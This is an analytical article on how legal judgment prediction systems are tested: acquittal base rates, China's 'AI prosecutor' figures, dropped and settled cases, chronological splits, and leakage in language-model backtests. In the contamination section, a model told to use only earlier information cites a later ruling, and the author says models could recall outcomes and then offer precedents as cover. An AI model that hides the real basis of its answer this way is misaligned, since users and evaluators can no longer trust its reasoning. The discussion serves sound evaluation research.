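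Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested the idea on real verdicts. They collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a later version of the Alibaba model, on the synthetic acquittals from *Beyond Guilt*. The model wrongly predicted a guilty verdict in 9.29% of the synthetic acquittals derived from CAIL2018, but in 82.93% of the Korean acquittals.

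The paper's own method, OBJECTION, uses the same small model as both judge and defence lawyer, with no extra training. The judge first sorts the facts by who acted, against whom, what they did and in what state of mind, then works through the three questions. At each question, the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer argues for the defendant, and the judge decides again. An answer in the defendant's favour ends the process with an acquittal.

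In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant, causing minor wounds. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived, and the man later died. The judge first found that this went beyond self-defence, because the knife was gone. The lawyer pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, who had called the police twice. The judge then accepted the defence.

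These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on the Korean cases. The last column gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | False guilty rate | False acquittal rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic acquittals | 82.93% | 50.12% | 33.5% |
| Schema and three steps, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% | 52.8% |
| Debate among copies of the model | 42.95% | 5.34% | 75.9% |
| Schema and three steps, with lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% | 76.0% |

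Jeong and Lee's abstract compares the 82.93% with the 16.69%, but the trained model is an odd baseline. It predicted guilty verdicts for 83% of the acquitted defendants but only 50% of the convicted ones. Reversing all its answers would have made it right about 70% of the time. A bias towards guilty verdicts would raise both percentages, so it cannot explain this gap. The model was trained on Chinese cases, and testing it on Korean ones may have lowered its accuracy as much as the synthetic acquittals did.

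A comparison with the same method without the lawyer is more informative. Adding the lawyer cut the false guilty rate from 84.49% to 16.69% and raised the false acquittal rate from 9.99% to 31.29%. Balanced accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, so the model got better at telling convictions from acquittals.

The debate method, in which copies of the model argue without fixed roles, achieved almost the same balanced accuracy, but it convicted more of the innocent and acquitted fewer of the guilty. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". Its advantage over debate is a different balance of errors, which someone who cares most about wrongful convictions may well prefer.

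The method worked less well with other models. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the false guilty rate on the Korean cases rose from 36.73% to 46.39% when the lawyer joined, while the false acquittal rate fell from 45.08% to 19.05%. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the false guilty rate fell from 90.19% to 29.89%. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still predicted guilty verdicts for 58% and 62% of the acquitted defendants with the lawyer's help. All five are small or older models, and today's strongest models may behave differently.

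The Korean acquittals are also not a random sample, because Jeong and Lee found them by searching judgments for terms such as "self-defence" and "lack of proof". The set may therefore favour cases with an easily named defence, and the lawyer's instructions mention some of the same defences. Jeong and Lee checked for this by splitting the results by the ground for acquittal. The false guilty rate was similar (17.08%) where the prosecution had failed to establish the offence, often for lack of evidence.

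The facts also come from judgments, so they may reveal the verdict. In one acquittal, the text describes the defendant grappling with his attacker "to restrain the victim while being assaulted", which is close to a finding of self-defence.

Many of the 404 false acquittals look like clerical slips. The model made 370 of them at the first question, and in roughly 68% of those it reasoned that the conduct met the definition of the offence but gave "no" as its final label. Fixing this could remove up to about 250 false acquittals. But the same slip may have produced some of the correct acquittals, so a tester should count how many before crediting those acquittals to the lawyer's arguments.

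### The same error rates among 100,000 defendants

Jeong and Lee defend the trade-off by pointing out that the false guilty rate falls by more than the false acquittal rate rises. This is true of the percentages, but it can be very misleading about the number of people affected, because far more defendants are convicted than acquitted.

Suppose courts judge 100,000 defendants and acquit 100 of them. This is several times the Chinese acquittal rate for 2025, so the example favors a system that looks for acquittals. The error rates come from the researchers' test of Qwen-2.5-7B on CAIL2018 cases, half of which were synthetic acquittals. Adding the lawyer lowered the false guilty rate from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised the false acquittal rate from 3.93% to 33.93%. The example is illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates on a real caseload.

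| | Always "guilty" | Schema and three steps | With the lawyer role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquitted, called not guilty | 0 | 47 | 89 |
| Acquitted, called guilty | 100 | 53 | 11 |
| Convicted, called guilty | 99,900 | 95,974 | 66,004 |
| Convicted, called not guilty | 0 | 3,926 | 33,896 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 96.0% | 66.1% |
| "Not guilty" answers that match an acquittal | None given | 1.2% | 0.3% |

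Accuracy ranks the three systems in the reverse order of how many acquittals they find. The rule that convicts everyone comes first, so a ministry that chose by accuracy would choose a system that is useless to an innocent defendant. The version that recognises 89 of the 100 acquittals comes last.

The false guilty rate is just as misleading on its own. The version with the lawyer predicts "not guilty" 33,985 times, and only 89 of those predictions match the court's verdict. Adding the lawyer role produces about 42 more correct acquittals and 29,970 more false ones, or roughly 700 false acquittals for each correct one. Jeong and Lee open their paper with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The lawyer role's ratio is about 70 times the maxim's ten to one, although on a test set with equal numbers of each verdict, it would add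 less than one false acquittal for each correct one.

The system could find 89 acquittals and beat "always guilty" on accuracy only if it wrongly predicted acquittal for fewer than 89 of the 99,900 convicted defendants. That is an error rate below 0.09%, compared with the 33.93% measured.

The system could still help an organisation that wants to find weak prosecutions and can read case files by hand. If it picked files at random, the organisation would have to read 1,000 for every acquittal it found. Using the system with the lawyer role, it would read about 380. Without the role, it would read about 85 but miss 53 of the 100 acquittals. Which version is better depends on how many files the organisation can read and how much it minds missing someone.

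A "false acquittal" in this table also means only that the system disagreed with the court, and some of the 99,900 convictions may be wrong. According to the Supreme People's Court, Chinese courts overturned the convictions of 116 people in 2021 and 39 in 2025 on retrial because of miscarriages of justice. A system that had predicted acquittal in those cases at the first trial would have scored lower on accuracy.

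### How many acquittals a test needs

The false guilty rate is calculated only from acquitted defendants, so the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many acquittals the test set contains. If one case in a thousand ends in acquittal, a paper that reports results for 10,000 cases has measured this rate on about ten people.

Suppose a developer claims that its system calls fewer than 5% of acquitted defendants guilty. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the system would have a 95% chance of getting each acquitted defendant right, and a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, chance of getting 59 right in a row. Testing the system on 59 acquittals without an error is therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With one error, the test needs 93 acquittals, and with two it needs 124.

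At one acquittal per thousand cases, a tester would need to draw about 60,000 cases at random to get 60 acquittals on average, and about 74,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least 60. At the Chinese rate for 2025, getting 60 would take closer to 290,000 cases on average. Japan's 76 acquittals from 2020 would be just enough for one such test if the system made no errors.

Collecting acquittals and convictions separately takes less work. A tester can take every acquittal from a given court and period, add a random sample of the convictions, and measure the error rate for each group. The tester needs all the acquittals, or a random selection of them, because a keyword search finds some kinds more easily than others.

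The tester then has to reweight the results to estimate performance on the real caseload. If a test includes all 100 acquittals and 1,000 of the 99,900 convictions, each sampled conviction represents 99.9 convictions in the caseload. Wrongly predicting an acquittal for one sampled conviction therefore counts as about 100 such errors in the caseload, as many as there are real acquittals.

Even if the system makes no errors on the 1,000 sampled convictions, its false acquittal rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 false acquittals in the caseload. In that case, even if the system recognised all 100 real acquittals, only a quarter of its "not guilty" answers would match an acquittal. Someone who plans to act on those answers needs a much larger sample of convictions.

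### Oversampling and reweighting in training

The shortage of acquittals also affects training. If only one case in a thousand is an acquittal, a model can be right on 99.9% of the training cases by always predicting conviction. Oversampling counters this by repeating the acquittals in the training data. Reweighting instead penalises the model more for each mistake on an acquittal. In this example, a mistake on an acquittal would need 999 times the weight of a mistake on a conviction for the two groups to count equally.

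Both methods give acquittals more weight in training, but they don't add information about them. CAIL-I has about 230 innocent suspects in its training set. Repeating their cases thousands of times would not teach a model about a defence that none of them raised, and the model might just memorise the details of those cases. Synthetic acquittals add variety, at the risk of adding artificial clues. Any repeated or rewritten copies must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data as the original case, or the test will include versions of cases the model was trained on.

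Oversampling and reweighting distort a model's probabilities just as balancing the training set does, and the same correction applies. A model trained as if the two verdicts were equally common might give a defendant a 90% chance of acquittal. If only one in a thousand defendants is acquitted, the corrected chance is about 0.9%. That is nine times the average, but a guilty verdict is still far more likely.

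For this reason, a ranking is often more useful than a verdict. A tester can sort the defendants by their estimated chance of acquittal and count the real acquittals among the top 1,000. Picking 1,000 of the 100,000 defendants at random would find one on average, so a system that found 30 would clearly have learned something, even if it never put anyone's chance of acquittal above 50%. Rankings also help testers compare methods such as the lawyer role and the debate. If a tester sets both to wrongly acquit the same share of convicted defendants, the one with the lower false guilty rate is better at telling acquitted defendants from convicted ones.

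## Judging prosecution and charge prediction when dropped cases are missing

A test that includes every acquitted defendant still leaves out the suspects whom prosecutors decided not to charge. In China, the Supreme People's Procuratorate counted 347,103 such suspects in 2025, nearly 1,200 for each defendant whom a court acquitted. Court judgments don't cover these suspects, so a dataset built from judgments contains none of the dropped cases.

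### Three questions behind the phrase "AI prosecutor"

The Procuratorate's annual report describes a case from Zhejiang province. An unlicensed motorcyclist called Hu knocked a woman down. Chen, a passer-by, thought Hu might flee and took the motorcycle's key. Hu later chased and beat Chen, who broke Hu's ribs while fighting back. The police referred Chen to prosecutors for intentional injury. In October 2025 the prosecutors found that Chen had acted in self-defence and brought no charge.

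A system could answer three different questions about Chen:

1. Which offence fits the description best? Intentional injury, as the police thought.
2. Should prosecutors bring a charge? The prosecutors decided that they should not.
3. Would a court convict? Nobody knows, because no court heard the case.

Press reports about "AI prosecutors" tend to treat these as the same. Most research on charge prediction covers only which offence fits. In *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2017) define the task as finding appropriate charges from the facts of a case. They took their labels from court judgments by matching the text against a list of charges. The labels in CAIL2018 also come from court cases. According to *A Multi-Source Heterogeneous Knowledge Injected Prompt Learning Method for Legal Charge Prediction* (2024), each description has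 exactly one of 196 charges, so a model trained on these descriptions would have to pick one for Chen too.

Choosing the offence can be very easy. In one sample description from that dataset, a defendant "stole a black Apple 7PLUS mobile phone", and the label is theft. In Chinese, the words for "stole" and "theft" share a character.

Other offences depend on details that a model may ignore. An and colleagues found that Lawformer, one of the models they tested, linked the phrase "did not pay back money" to misappropriation of funds whatever the context. That offence involves keeping the money for more than three months and not returning it before the investigation. The same phrase can also describe a failure to repay after the investigation has begun, which is irrelevant to the charge.

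### What the 97% from Shanghai measured

The best-known figure for charge prediction comes from the prosecutors' office in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges* (2021), the office built and tested a system that could file a charge with more than 97% accuracy. Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project, and the researchers published a paper in the Chinese journal *Management Review* in December 2021. The system ran on a desktop computer and used 1,000 features of a written case description to choose among eight common offences:

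- dangerous driving
- theft
- fraud
- credit card fraud
- intentional injury
- running a gambling business
- obstructing officials at work
- "picking quarrels and provoking trouble"

A second account, Science and Technology Daily's *AI Prosecutor Gets Better at Handling Crime* (2022), differs on two important points. This is what the two accounts say about the things a reader needs to know:

| Question | Answer in the press accounts |
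|---|---|
| What did the system have to match? | A charge, according to the South China Morning Post. Whether a person is guilty, according to Science and Technology Daily. |
| Were the 17,000 cases for training or testing? | Training in the first account, testing in the second |
| Who wrote the descriptions, and when? | A human, with no job or date given |
| How common was each offence? | Not stated |
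| Did the data include uncharged suspects? | Not stated |
| What would a simple rule have scored? | Not stated |

These accounts are not enough to settle any of the six questions. The *Management Review* paper may answer some of them, and anyone who wants to rely on the 97% figure should check the paper first.

The figure most likely measures how often the system picked the recorded offence. The researchers said that later versions could bring several charges against one suspect, which implies that this version chose only one. Neither account mentions "no charge" as a possible answer. The South China Morning Post also reported that another tool, System 206, would assess the evidence after the system had chosen the charge. If this reading is right, the phrase "whether a person is guilty" in the second account is a mistake.

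It matters who wrote the case descriptions, because police, prosecutors and judges all write their accounts after deciding on an offence, and their wording may reveal it.

National figures give a rough idea of the missing baseline. In 2025 Chinese prosecutors charged 230,423 people with dangerous driving, the most common offence. Theft, fraud, running a gambling operation and intentional injury were also in the top ten. The tenth offence on the list had 27,869 people charged, so each of the other three Shanghai offences had at most that many. Dangerous driving therefore made up between 31% and 34% of charges for the eight offences combined. If the mix in Shanghai was similar, always answering "dangerous driving" would have been right about a third of the time, far below the system's 97%.

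A list of keywords would be a harder baseline to beat, because a blood alcohol reading or a credit card in the description points strongly to one offence. The difficult choices are between similar offences, such as intentional injury and picking quarrels, or fraud and credit card fraud. If such choices arise in 10% of cases, a system that gets 70% of them right and every easy case right scores 97% overall. That figure would be a poor guide to how well the system handles the cases in which a prosecutor might want help.

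### How Chinese prosecutors use AI in 2026

More recent accounts describe tools that help prosecutors rather than bring charges. The Procuratorate said in March 2026 that it was piloting systems to assist with every stage of a criminal case. Prosecutors in Anhui province launched such a system in April 2025. It reviews files, drafts documents, looks for inconsistencies and suggests which statutes apply, according to *China*, the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system. The survey found no national rules specifically about AI in criminal proceedings as of August 2025.

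Shanghai's prosecutors are seeking a supplier for a 2026 upgrade of their system. The procurement document, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, covers twelve offences, including five of the eight from 2021. The software would read the files investigators send, list contradictions in the evidence, suggest questions for the suspect and draft the prosecutor's review report. That report ends with an opinion on the case, so the software would be closely involved in the charging decision even if a human makes it. The document also sets a target of at least 90% accuracy for the system's answers, but the table of targets does not define a correct answer.

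A planned function that compares the police recommendation, the indictment and the judgment in the same case would be useful to testers. With all three, a tester could measure how often a system agrees with the police, with prosecutors and with the court, instead of reporting one accuracy figure for an unspecified mix of the three.

Fei and Wu (2025), writing in the prosecutors' own newspaper, insist that the prosecutor must remain the only decision-maker and review any AI conclusion independently. Wu and Lin's study of Shanghai prosecutors, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, suggests this may be hard. The prosecutors used System 206, which recommends similar cases and predicts sentences, and found it very hard to depart from a predicted sentence once they had seen it. Some may also show the prediction to a suspect when negotiating a guilty plea, although defence lawyers have no access to the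 system.

Wu and Lin also report that judges accepted 75.8% of sentencing recommendations made with the system's help and 65.6% of those made without it. The difference may be due to prosecutors using the system in simpler cases rather than to better recommendations. The Blavatnik School of Government says that System 206 also gives sentencing recommendations to judges. If a prosecutor and a judge both consult the same prediction, they will agree more often whether or not the sentence is right.

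### Why outcomes exist only for the cases that prosecutors passed on

An earlier decision-maker determines which cases get a recorded outcome, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In criminal justice the problem builds up in stages, because the police decide whom to refer and prosecutors decide whom to charge before a court can convict or acquit. A suspect whose case is dropped has no verdict, and treating that as an acquittal would be a guess.

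Each stage removes different cases. In 2025 prosecutors charged about 80% of suspects whose cases they decided, but roughly 90% of those referred for dangerous driving. They also charged 29,000 people the police had not referred, and had the police close 44,000 cases that should never have been opened. A dataset of charged suspects is therefore a poor sample of the people police investigate.

Here is a simple example. Suppose the police refer 1,000 suspects, prosecutors charge 800, and courts convict all 800. A system trained on charged cases picks the recorded offence for 776 of them, which is 97%. It also picks an offence for each of the 200 dropped suspects, because it has no other answer. If we read each answer as a prediction that a court would convict, its performance on all suspects depends on a number that nobody has observed:

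| Dropped suspects whom a court would have convicted | 0 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct offence among charged suspects | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct predictions of conviction among charged suspects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct predictions of conviction among all suspects | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The usual test gives the same result in every column. Without more information, the honest way to report the last row is as a range from 80% to 100%.

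The reasons for dropping cases can narrow the range. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of non-prosecution in China. In the first, prosecutors find the evidence insufficient. In statutory non-prosecution, they find that the conduct is not criminal or that the law excludes liability, as in Chen's case. In discretionary non-prosecution, they decide that the suspect committed a crime but does not need punishment. Courts would probably have convicted many people in the discretionary group and few in the other two.

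Even for the charged suspects, a prediction that matches the record does not mean the charge was right. The South China Morning Post calls picking quarrels a catch-all charge that the authorities often use to stifle dissent. A system that learned to apply it to protesters would score very well because it matched past charging decisions. If prosecutors then relied on the system, their new decisions would agree with it even more closely, and its score on the next test would rise.

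### Adding the files of dropped cases

The most direct remedy is to include non-prosecution decisions in the data. Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 Chinese decisions from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges, and had language models choose between prosecution and the three kinds of non-prosecution. The input described the suspect, the procedure so far, the facts and the evidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the seven models in the main test, with an accuracy of 87%. The models' published scores imply that about 84% to 90% of the cases were prosecutions, so always answering "prosecute" would have been about as accurate. Macro-F1 is more informative here, and Gemini scored 0.72. It scored 0.84 when it had to name the charge in CAIL2018 cases, even though that task has around 200 possible answers instead of four.

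Lu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle most with statutory and discretionary non-prosecution. Their own results suggest that these are different problems. For some experiments they used a smaller test with 25 cases of each decision, and Gemini's F1 scores changed considerably:

| Decision | All 4,630 cases | 100 cases, 25 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Insufficient evidence | 0.83 | 0.86 |
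| Statutory non-prosecution | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Discretionary non-prosecution | 0.58 | 0.66 |

In the full test, a few mistakes among the many prosecuted cases can outnumber the correct answers for a rare decision. When the test has equal numbers of each decision, most of the difficulty with statutory non-prosecution disappears. Discretionary decisions remain hard, which makes sense because they depend on what a prosecutor thinks a suspect deserves. The equal-numbers test has only 25 cases of each kind, so its scores are rough.

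Giving a model more dropped cases in training did not help much. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with a reward for each correct decision, and raised the share of insufficient-evidence cases in the training data to 55%. The model then found 91% of such cases in the test, up from 24%, but its precision fell from 64% to 8% because it gave that answer more often without getting better at recognizing when it applied.

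Using these files as labels also assumes, among other things, that the published files are typical, but Chinese prosecutors publish non-prosecution decisions far less often than indictments. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they defend the unequal mix in their test as the one a system would face in use. That mix comes from public websites and may differ from the mix of cases prosecutors handle.

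The text is another problem because prosecutors wrote it after deciding. The researchers had legal experts delete giveaways, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient. But where the facts were too brief to support the decision, the experts added to them. These additions may have made the cases more readable, but they may also have introduced new clues to the answer.

A non-prosecution file records a prosecutor's decision, so evaluators can use it to test whether a system would have dropped the same case. They need other evidence to judge whether the prosecutor was right to drop it.

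### Reviewing a random sample of suspects

Independent reviewers can supply some of that evidence. A tester would draw a random sample from everyone the police referred, remove the prosecutors' decision and anything written after it from each file, and ask several experienced lawyers whether they would charge. The tester could then compare the system's answers with the lawyers', both for suspects who were charged and for those whose cases were dropped.

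Suppose the reviewers read 100 randomly chosen dropped files and would have charged 30 of the suspects. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so they would probably have charged between 21% and 39% of all dropped suspects. Without the review, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The method assumes that the reviewers apply the right standard and that the file contains what they need. The second assumption is doubtful for dropped cases, because investigators often stop collecting evidence once a case looks weak. Reviewers will also disagree, and a tester should publish how often. If two reviewers agree on only 80% of files, a system that agrees with one of them 80% of the time is doing about as well as the other reviewer.

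Existing complaints procedures cannot replace a random sample. In 2025, prosecutors changed earlier decisions not to arrest or charge 159 people after the police asked them to reconsider. The police choose which decisions to challenge, and prosecutors review them, so this number is weak evidence about the decisions the police did not challenge.

Later evidence occasionally shows whether prosecutors made the right decision. Prosecutors in Gansu refused to approve the arrest of a man named Zhao for a robbery and double killing in 2009, because his confession contradicted itself and blood at the scene came from someone else. In December 2024 the police matched that blood to another suspect, and a court convicted two people in February 2026. Such cases are valuable for checking a system, but they are too rare and unusual to be used to estimate an error rate.

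### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Another remedy uses differences in how strict officials are. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to release or jail defendants before trial. Researchers can see whether a released defendant fails to return to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done.

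Lenient judges release more people, so more of their defendants have a known outcome. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released and had an algorithm pick some of them to jail, until the release rate fell to that of stricter judges. Everyone the algorithm did not pick had in fact been released, so the researchers knew how they had behaved. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges' choices at the same release rate.

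A similar test could work for prosecutors. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 similar suspects. One charges 900, and courts acquit 45 of them. The other charges 800, and courts acquit 24. The tester asks a system to drop 100 of the first office's 900 cases. If those 100 include 30 of the acquitted defendants, 15 acquittals remain among 800 charges, fewer than the second office's 24. If they include only 15, then 30 acquittals remain, and the system has done worse than the second office's prosecutors.

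This comparison is fair only if the offices receive similar suspects. In New York, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, but one prosecutors' office may get most of the difficult frauds. The comparison also assumes that both offices have the same aims. The second office may drop some strong cases out of mercy, and counting acquittals gives it no credit for that. Finally, the method can test only decisions to drop cases that another office would charge. If every office drops cases like Chen's, no verdict can show whether a system would be right to charge them.

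The method would have almost nothing to measure in China, where courts acquitted one person for about every 4,800 charged in 2025. At that rate, an office that charged 800 people a year would average about one acquittal every six years. The method is better suited to places where courts acquit more often.

### Civil disputes that settle before judgment

Civil court records have a similar gap, because most disputes that settle never reach a judgment. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, set out a simple model of which disputes do reach one. In the model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they go to trial only if their estimates differ by enough to outweigh the cost.

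Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 60%, a trial is worth $50,000 to the plaintiff after costs. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50%, the defendant expects a trial to cost $60,000. Both would gain from any settlement between those sums. If the plaintiff's estimate were 80%, the plaintiff would want at least $70,000 and the defendant would still pay no more than $60,000, so they would go to court. With these amounts, the case would go to trial whenever the plaintiff's estimate exceeded the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points.

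Large gaps between the two sides' estimates of their chances are more likely when a case is close. If the law and evidence clearly favour one side, both lawyers will usually see it and settle. Priest and Klein concluded that when both sides have equal stakes and estimate their chances well, plaintiffs should win about half the cases that go to trial, however strong or weak the average dispute is.

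Real win rates often differ from this. At the UK Employment Tribunal, for example, most wage-deduction claims that reached a hearing in 2011–12 succeeded, while most race discrimination claims failed. One possible reason is that the two sides have unequal stakes. An employer that fears for its reputation may settle the discrimination claims it could lose and fight only those it expects to win.

Missing cases can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy. Prosecutors tend to drop doubtful cases, which leaves convictions that are easy to predict, while civil parties tend to settle the clear cases, so the disputes that reach judgment are hard to predict. A system that scores 65% on civil judgments might do better on the disputes that settled, but nobody can check this from the judgments.

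Lera and colleagues addressed part of the problem by including settlement among the outcomes their model could predict. This helps clients who want to know how a lawsuit is likely to end. But a client deciding whether to accept a settlement offer also needs to know what a court would award if they refused, and records of settled cases don't include that.

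## Testing on later cases that the model cannot have read about

A system that predicts both settlements and judgments can still get an inflated score if it learned from rulings that came after the ones in its test. Someone forecasting a 2016 judgment in 2015 could not consult a judgment from 2017. Many tests let systems learn from later rulings, and a language model may have been trained on them even when researchers have sorted their own data by date.

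### Random and chronological splits

Researchers usually pick their test cases at random from the whole collection. Suppose ten prisoners complain to the European Court of Human Rights about the same overcrowded prison, and the Court finds a violation each time. If nine of these cases are in the training set and the tenth is in the test set, a model can get the tenth right by recognising the prison's name. This might also help it predict the outcome of another complaint about that prison, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well the model would predict disputes the Court has not seen before.

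Such groups can be hard to spot because the Court sometimes merges applications about the same events when it notifies the government and separates them for the decision, or does the reverse. When several early summaries led to one judgment, Medvedeva and colleagues kept only one of them, chosen at random, in their 2021 dataset.

A random split also hides changes in the law. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private correspondence, a term that meant something very different 40 years ago. If the Court changed its approach to emails in 2010, a random split would put some of the new rulings in the training set, and the model could apply them to test cases from the same period. A forecaster working in 2009 would have had only the old rulings.

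A chronological split trains the system on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. Related cases can still fall on both sides of the dividing date, but the system can only apply an older ruling to a newer dispute, as a lawyer could. To see how much of the score comes from these related cases, testers can report results separately for disputes with no related case in the training data.

The dividing date should be the day someone would make the forecast, which can be years before the ruling. If the Court notifies a government of a case in 2012 and decides it in 2016, a lawyer advising the applicant in 2012 cannot use a model trained on rulings from 2013 to 2015.

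### European Court cases from future years

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, measured the difference between the two kinds of split. They used cases on the ban on torture (Article 3), the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and the right to private life (Article 8). For the chronological tests, they trained a word-count model on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014–15 and 2016–17. In another test, they trained it only on cases up to 2005. Every test set had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would score 50%.

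| Test | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, all training cases | 80% | 80% | 72% | 77% |
| Random split, fewer training cases | 78% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Trained to 2013, tested on 2014–15 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Trained to 2013, tested on 2016–17 | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Trained to 2005, tested on 2016–17 | 69% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

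The second row rules out the smaller training set as the explanation for the lower accuracy on later cases. Training only on cases up to 2013 leaves less data, so the researchers reran the random test with the same smaller number of cases, and accuracy fell by just one point. They also chose the model's settings again using only the cases up to 2013, because settings chosen on cases from all years would have drawn on information from the later cases.

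The individual figures are rough because each future test set had only 52 to 140 cases. The two periods together contain 490 cases, and the model was right in about 67% of them, with a margin of error of about four points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 76%, but it could easily explain the two-point difference between 2014–15 and 2016–17.

The last row reflects two changes. Stopping at 2005 widened the gap between training and testing, and it cut the training data to between a third and a half of its former size. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling suggest that the issues under Article 8 changed more in those years than those under the other two articles. This is plausible, because the Article 3 model had even fewer training cases than the Article 8 model (112 against 144) and lost only one point. But the Article 8 model was tested on only 56 cases, too few to show whether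 a model that scores 46% is guessing or modestly successful.

None of these tests separates the effect of related cases from the effect of changes in the law. A tester could do so by adding a random split that puts each group of related cases entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Any drop in accuracy from the ordinary random split would reflect the related cases, and a further drop under the chronological split would suggest change over time.

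Another of their experiments shows how a random split can affect the way researchers interpret a result. A model given only the judges' surnames averaged 65% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that judges have a large influence on the decision. But the judge from the accused state always sits on the case, and judges serve for limited periods, so the surnames also reveal the state and the approximate date. In the training data, Lech Garlicki, the Polish judge, sat in 38 cases without a violation of Article 13 and six with one. This may have more to do with the complaints against Poland in those years than with Garlicki. A chronological test would be harder for such a model because it would include judges whose names were not in the training data.

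Even the tests on future years used facts taken from finished judgments, so they still measured outcome classification.

### Rulings that a language model may remember

Researchers who test a language model rarely control what it learned from. Its developer trained it on a huge body of text that may include the test cases, or news reports and law professors' articles about them, a problem called pretraining contamination. Even if researchers put all the 2019 cases in the test set and give the model solved examples only from 2018 or earlier, a model trained in 2025 may have memorized the 2019 rulings.

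The problem affects any backtest, in which a system forecasts past events as if their outcomes were still unknown. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026) proposes a way to measure it. The researchers tell a model to use only information from before a given date and to list the facts behind its forecast. Then they check when each fact became public. They measure each fact's influence by rerunning the forecast with different subsets of the facts. The contamination score is the share of the total influence that comes from facts published after the date.

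Researchers tried this on three tasks with Qwen3.5-35B, a model from Alibaba. One task was to forecast the outcomes of 100 US Supreme Court cases, each as of a date between the oral argument and the decision. The others were to estimate basketball players' salaries and to rank shares by their returns during the first months of the pandemic.

| Task | Told to ignore later facts | Also given date-filtered search | Search, with later facts removed |
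|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 11.7% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Basketball salaries | 58.5% | 61.7% | 12.8% |
| Share returns | 26.0% | 73.3% | 12.2% |

The legal task had the least contamination under all three conditions, and removing the later facts hardly changed the quality of the forecasts. Zhang, Chen and Stadie explain that court decisions depend mostly on precedents, statutes and procedural history, which are public long before the ruling. A model therefore needs later information less when predicting rulings than when ranking shares just before a pandemic.

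Some cases were more extreme than the average suggests. Joyce Hargress had appealed to a federal court in Atlanta after the government denied her disability benefits. The model gave her no chance of winning, and all five facts it listed described the court's decision against her. That decision came two months after the cutoff date for information the model was supposed to use. When the researchers removed those facts and asked again, the model gave her a 15% chance, citing the deference that courts show in such appeals.

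The model dated the ruling to 11 January 2018, almost seven weeks before the real date. It may have recalled the case imperfectly, or it may have made up a likely ruling, since it treated these appeals as hard to win. Either way, it reasoned from a decision that did not yet exist.

The method can also miss contamination, because it examines only the facts that the model lists. A model could recall who won and then cite respectable precedents for that result, particularly if it has been told not to use later information. This is easy to do in law because there are usually precedents on both sides. The 11.7% is therefore stronger evidence that some contamination exists than that the rest of the reasoning is free of it.

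### Search results from after the forecast date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and testers use a search engine's date filter to try to keep out later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this method on about 390 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model check the pages for later information. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

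The later information got in by four routes:

- The publisher had updated an old page.
- An old article had a list of recent headlines beside it.
- The page showed a wrong date.
- A supposedly complete timeline ran past the forecast date without mentioning the event, which implied that it had not happened.

Pages about court cases seem especially exposed to the first route. A law firm might publish a page when a lawsuit begins and add the result two years later, but the search engine may still list the page under its original date.

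El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 for which a page revealed the answer and gave a language model different sets of pages. They measured its errors with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.11 with pages that revealed the answer or pointed strongly to it, so almost all of its apparent skill came from the leaks. The questions were not about courts in particular, and the researchers chose ones with a known leak, so the size of the effect would differ in a legal test.

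Choosing recent cases does not solve this problem. Zhang, Chen and Stadie also tested three models on 827 general questions whose answers emerged after the models' training ended. Contamination was at most 0.6% without search, but 17–19% with date-filtered search. A tester can turn search off, or let the system search only copies of web pages saved before the ruling.

### Checks for remembered cases and their limits

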